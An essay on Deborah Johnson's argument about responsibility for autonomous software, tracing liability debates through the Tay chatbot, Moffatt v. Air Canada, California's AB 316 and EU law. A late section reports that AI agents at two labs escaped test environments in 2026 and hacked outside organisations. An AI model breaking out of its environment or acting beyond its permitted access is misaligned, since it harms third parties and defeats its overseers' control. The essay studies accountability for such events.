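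Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a gap at all. Oimann and Tollon explain that he thinks the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to adapt. John Danaher suggested that people may want to punish someone for harm by a robot and find nobody who deserves it, but in his later *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. This is compatible with Johnson's claim that a gap depends on human choices. However, Danaher thinks people should sometimes choose a gap, whereas Johnson saw good reasons to resist one for technologies with a powerful role in people's lives.

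### Responsibility in a crowd

In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel (2017) uses Johnson's work to illustrate the view that machines are tools and that only humans can be responsible for what those tools do. He argues that learning systems challenge this view. One of his examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on social media in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it and soon posted racist remarks, which its programmers had not intended.

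Microsoft first told news organisations that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse the chatbot. A vice-president later apologised and said that the company would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious users. Gunkel found this unsatisfying, because Microsoft took responsibility for its lack of foresight but not for the posts. Still, the company had to explain itself in public, and it took the chatbot offline. Bovens's definition requires little more than this. Gunkel has shown that people can disagree about how much a company should answer for, but he hasn't shown that nobody has to answer.

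Gunkel also worries that companies will hesitate to release learning systems if they must answer for everything the systems do. He grants that this caution could be good, as it is when companies have to test new drugs. Johnson wanted to keep this pressure on developers.

Gunkel's more serious criticism is that when responsibility is spread across a network of people and machines, each member can pass it to another. He applies this criticism to Johnson too, because she wrote in 2006 that the intentions of designers and users work together with the computer system. At the Nuremberg trials, subordinates said that they had only followed orders. After US soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, senior officials blamed a few people in the lower ranks. According to Gunkel, the network behind the 2008 financial crisis was so complex that nobody could identify who was responsible.

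These examples are a problem for Johnson's remedy. She wanted people to see software as part of a larger system so that nobody could avoid responsibility by blaming the program, but people in a larger system can also blame one another. They can deflect responsibility in the way she feared in 2011 even when the system includes no machine that people call autonomous.

The fourth of Johnson and Noorman's principles offers a partial solution, since people find it harder to pass on a duty clearly assigned to them in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly argues, against Sparrow, that the military chain of command makes it possible to determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. But the companies that write, sell and use a piece of software usually have no single hierarchy with the authority to assign duties, as an army does, so they have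 to agree on their duties by contract or have a regulator impose them.

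## Can ethical argument shape a technology early in its development?

In her chapter for Marchant and colleagues, Johnson considered the objection that her concern is premature. A critic could say that the metaphor of software as an autonomous agent is useful now, and that if such programs start to hurt people, the public, the courts or politicians will respond and work out who is accountable, even if the companies behind the software did not settle their duties in advance.

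The objection is awkward for Johnson because it fits her own account of technology. If many social forces shape a technology over a long period, ethical concerns can come in at almost any point, so nobody has to raise them at the beginning.

### The case for waiting

Johnson found this approach in Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), although they did not state it as an argument. She reports that they made three predictions. Existing product safety law would stretch to cover artificial agents in the short term. Courts would deal with dangerous practices first, and legislatures later. Companies would stress how hard it is to determine liability and encourage no-fault insurance, which pays victims without anyone having to establish who was to blame.

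Johnson replied with a comparison from medicine. When scientists first had to get informed consent from their subjects, some thought the rule would slow their research. Medical researchers now accept it, and they have probably learned different things than they would have without it. Johnson concluded that an ethical requirement, like funding, is one of many influences on research, and that it does not obstruct a technology that would otherwise have emerged in a predetermined form.

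The comparison shows that researchers can get used to a moral constraint, but it is poor evidence that acting early works. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which made voluntary consent its first principle, came out of the trial of doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The US Congress passed its main law on human research subjects in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. In both cases the rules came after the harm, as Johnson's critic would expect, though that harm is also a good reason not to wait.

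Johnson also admitted that raising ethical concerns early may discourage work that would have been fruitful and morally harmless. But if ethicists wait, the technology may run into trouble with the public or the law. She called the choice "not a simple question" and did not offer a way to weigh the two risks.

### Too little knowledge, then too little control

David Collingridge described a harder version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot predict its social effects. By the time they discover the bad effects, the technology is so embedded in the economy and everyday life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British inquiry into the motor car, whose members thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

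Collingridge's problem counts against both Johnson and her critic. The critic assumes society will still be able to respond later, and Johnson assumes ethicists can know early enough what to respond to. The philosopher Philip Brey (2012), in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT*, similarly warns that if ethicists wait to speak until a technology's effects are clear, the technology will be much harder to steer.

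In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann criticized a habit of reasoning in speculative work on the ethics of nanotechnology. An ethicist supposes that if some remarkable technology were possible, it would raise serious problems, and then argues that society must therefore prepare for them now. The ethicist thereby treats a mere possibility as something like a forecast, although nobody has shown that it is likely. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical attention on imaginary problems at the expense of actual ones.

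Some of the literature that Nordmann criticised came from the same burst of interest in "nanoethics" that Johnson presented as a promising precedent. Her worst case also begins with the word "suppose". But her argument does not depend on the whole scenario. By 2011, the possibility that a program that learns would harm somebody was not remote.

### Brey's three levels

Brey tried to make looking ahead more systematic. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), he distinguishes two approaches. A cautious ethicist considers only the issues that will arise however a technology develops. For example, people knew early on that any form of nuclear power would produce radioactive waste. A bolder ethicist forecasts particular devices and uses, identifying many more issues but also making more mistakes.

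Brey preferred forecasting, and proposed that ethicists examine a technology at three levels:

- At the level of the technology, they study its general features and techniques. Engineers are the best source of information here.
- At the level of the artifact, they study the kinds of device or procedure that the technology is likely to produce.
- At the level of the application, they study how particular people will use these devices in particular settings.

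For the artifact and application levels, Brey recommends using existing forecasts and panels of experts, including historians and sociologists of technology as well as engineers. Ethicists may also take ideas from company documents or even science fiction, if they then check whether the ideas are feasible. He admits that there is no secure way to make such forecasts and that they will always miss some uses.

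Johnson's argument applies mostly at the level of the technology. Anyone who builds a program that learns and acts without step-by-step control will face the question of who answers for it, whatever the program is for. This makes her argument fairly safe from Collingridge's and Nordmann's objections, but it also makes the argument less useful to designers. An airline that wants a chatbot to answer questions about refunds would need an analysis of that application to learn which promises the chatbot might make and who will check them.

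### Lazar's technological horizon

In his April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar argues that Johnson's approach is especially appropriate when four conditions hold:

1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. Companies could put a discovery into widespread use soon after researchers make it.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

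Lazar argues that AI meets all four, though he grants that the second is disputed. Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly, as many earlier technologies did. He replies that billions of people already use software that a company can update overnight.

To avoid idle speculation, Lazar confines most of his method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible futures that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within it, ethicists should ask which features of a plausible system would make a particular harm or benefit more likely, rather than try to predict everything that will happen. For example, if a few large platform companies supply everyone's AI agents, those companies will probably gain more power over their users, though other forces could offset this tendency.

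The method answers Nordmann's objection fairly well, because the "if" has to be a plausible extension of something that exists. It helps less with surprises. Lazar thinks even AI able to transform every part of society may lie within the horizon, though he acknowledges that experts disagree.

Lazar also offers an example of success. Researchers warned that machine learning would discriminate against minorities if companies used it carelessly, and the harm so far has been smaller than their warnings might have suggested. He credits the researchers, who exposed the biases, proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems. His explanation is plausible, but he does not compare it with others, such as slower adoption, and it is hard to tell whether the warnings worked or were exaggerated.

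Lazar is more pessimistic than Johnson about the fields she used as examples. He thinks ethicists have had little real influence on nanotechnology or medicine, where they mostly advise on whether scientists should proceed. The designers of an AI agent can change how it behaves, so an ethical argument can affect the product directly. By that standard, software agents are better suited to Johnson's approach than the fields she cited as precedents.

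### A chatbot's promise

Johnson wrote that in 2011 no major statute or leading court decision had broadly settled liability for software in the United States. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts legal principles, had approved principles for software contracts in 2009, but she thought these mainly showed how complicated the subject was. Some of this uncertainty has lasted. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still discussed what would follow "if courts determine some AI applications are products". It also listed lawsuits over human conduct, in which plaintiffs accused companies of using software to discriminate or fix prices, or of carelessly letting children use harmful chatbots.

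A small Canadian case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes closer to what Johnson feared. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, a customer could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page of the website, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. An employee of the airline later admitted that the chatbot's words had been "misleading", but the airline refused to pay.

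Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for the whole site. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

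Rivers treated the program as part of something the company ran, as Johnson would have done. He applied an ordinary rule about negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that what it tells its customers is accurate. He didn't need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave him no information about it. The inference in Johnson's scenario, that nobody is responsible for a program because nobody understands it, played no part in his decision.

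The case is weaker evidence about the word "autonomous". The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports attributed it to the airline and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) repeats one of those reports. The argument he recorded would have covered human staff too. Calling the chatbot an "agent" should not have helped the airline either, since the law often holds a business responsible for what its agents do. The dispute was also over a few hundred dollars, and an employee represented the airline, so a court might find the question harder in a case with a more serious injury and better-prepared defendants.

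### California removes an excuse

Without waiting for such a case, Californian Assemblywoman Maggy Krell proposed a bill, AB 316, to stop defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. Two industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, called it premature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Chamber of Progress objected that it put "the cart before the horse", because people were still discussing how to divide liability among those who build a model, build products on it or use those products. TechNet feared that companies would become liable for any harm connected with AI, even if they had been careful.

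One of the bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, replied that courts are slow, claiming they had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the product liability law that applies to a corner shop. The committee's staff agreed that the bill dealt with a "theoretical defense", which no defendant appeared to have used in California and which would probably fail. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it. Legislators were acting ahead of the problem, as Johnson had recommended, although the Assembly committee's analysis does not cite her.

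The California Assembly passed AB 316 in a final vote of 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The governor signed it in October 2025, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The bill added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which someone who "developed, modified, or used" AI may no longer argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

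The section does not make anyone liable, so a victim must still prove the rest of the case. Defendants may present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the Senate's final debate, notes that amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

These exceptions matter when a program has learned something unexpected. In May 2025 the Assembly committee quoted an analysis according to which the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably". Under the final text, a company cannot plead that its program acted on its own, but it can offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the program did. Courts will have to distinguish these two arguments, so Matthias's problem of machines that nobody can predict remains as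 a legal question.

### Europe makes software a product

American law has not settled whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product. The revised directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces a 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

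The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. This could be very hard when nobody outside the company can examine the software, so courts may order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

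When judges decide whether a product was defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. These rules make manufacturers partly responsible for opacity and learning, as Johnson wanted. But manufacturers can generally still avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

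In 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims in which the victim must prove fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal after announcing in February 2025 that it foresaw no agreement. Victims who sue over carelessness therefore still depend on national rules, which differ from country to country.

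Wallach and Allen's predictions have held up quite well against this record. A tribunal decided Moffatt's claim under existing law, and legislators in Europe extended product liability to cover software. TechNet stressed that liability is hard to determine when several parties build and use a system. But neither TechNet nor Chamber of Progress asked for no-fault insurance in the arguments that the Assembly committee printed.

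### Who has to answer for the agents that escaped

A more serious test began in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission sent them requests for information in October. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). These could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

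The Commission has asked the two companies for more information about the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, it has had the power since August 2026 to fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. These enforcement powers satisfy Bovens's definition of accountability, whereas the companies' disclosures alone did not.

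The companies may still avoid a penalty, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the law covered such incidents. Stanciuc adds that the Commission might treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The legal dispute is about when a developer's duties begin, which Johnson's advice about wording does not address.

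### How much of Johnson's scenario has happened

Today's agents meet some of the five conditions in her worst case:

1. *Important work.* Today's agents largely meet this condition. Companies use agents to write software, and the breaches of 2026 show that agents can do serious damage outside the company that runs them.
2. *Opacity.* They partly meet this one. People can often reconstruct what an agent did, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that nobody can clearly explain many of the outputs of machine learning.
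3. *A catastrophe.* None of these cases comes near the disasters that Johnson imagined.
4. *A demand for someone to answer.* Moffatt made one, and the Commission is making one now.
5. *The reply that no human is responsible.* Air Canada came closest to this, and it lost.

Meanwhile, the words that Johnson opposed have become standard. Engineers, journalists and regulators all write about AI agents, and the Assembly committee described the ability to "learn and act autonomously" as the hallmark of AI. Even the section of the California Civil Code that bars defendants from using AI's autonomy as an excuse defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The legislators evidently shared Johnson's worry that companies would be tempted to blame the machine, but did not think they had to change the vocabulary to prevent this.
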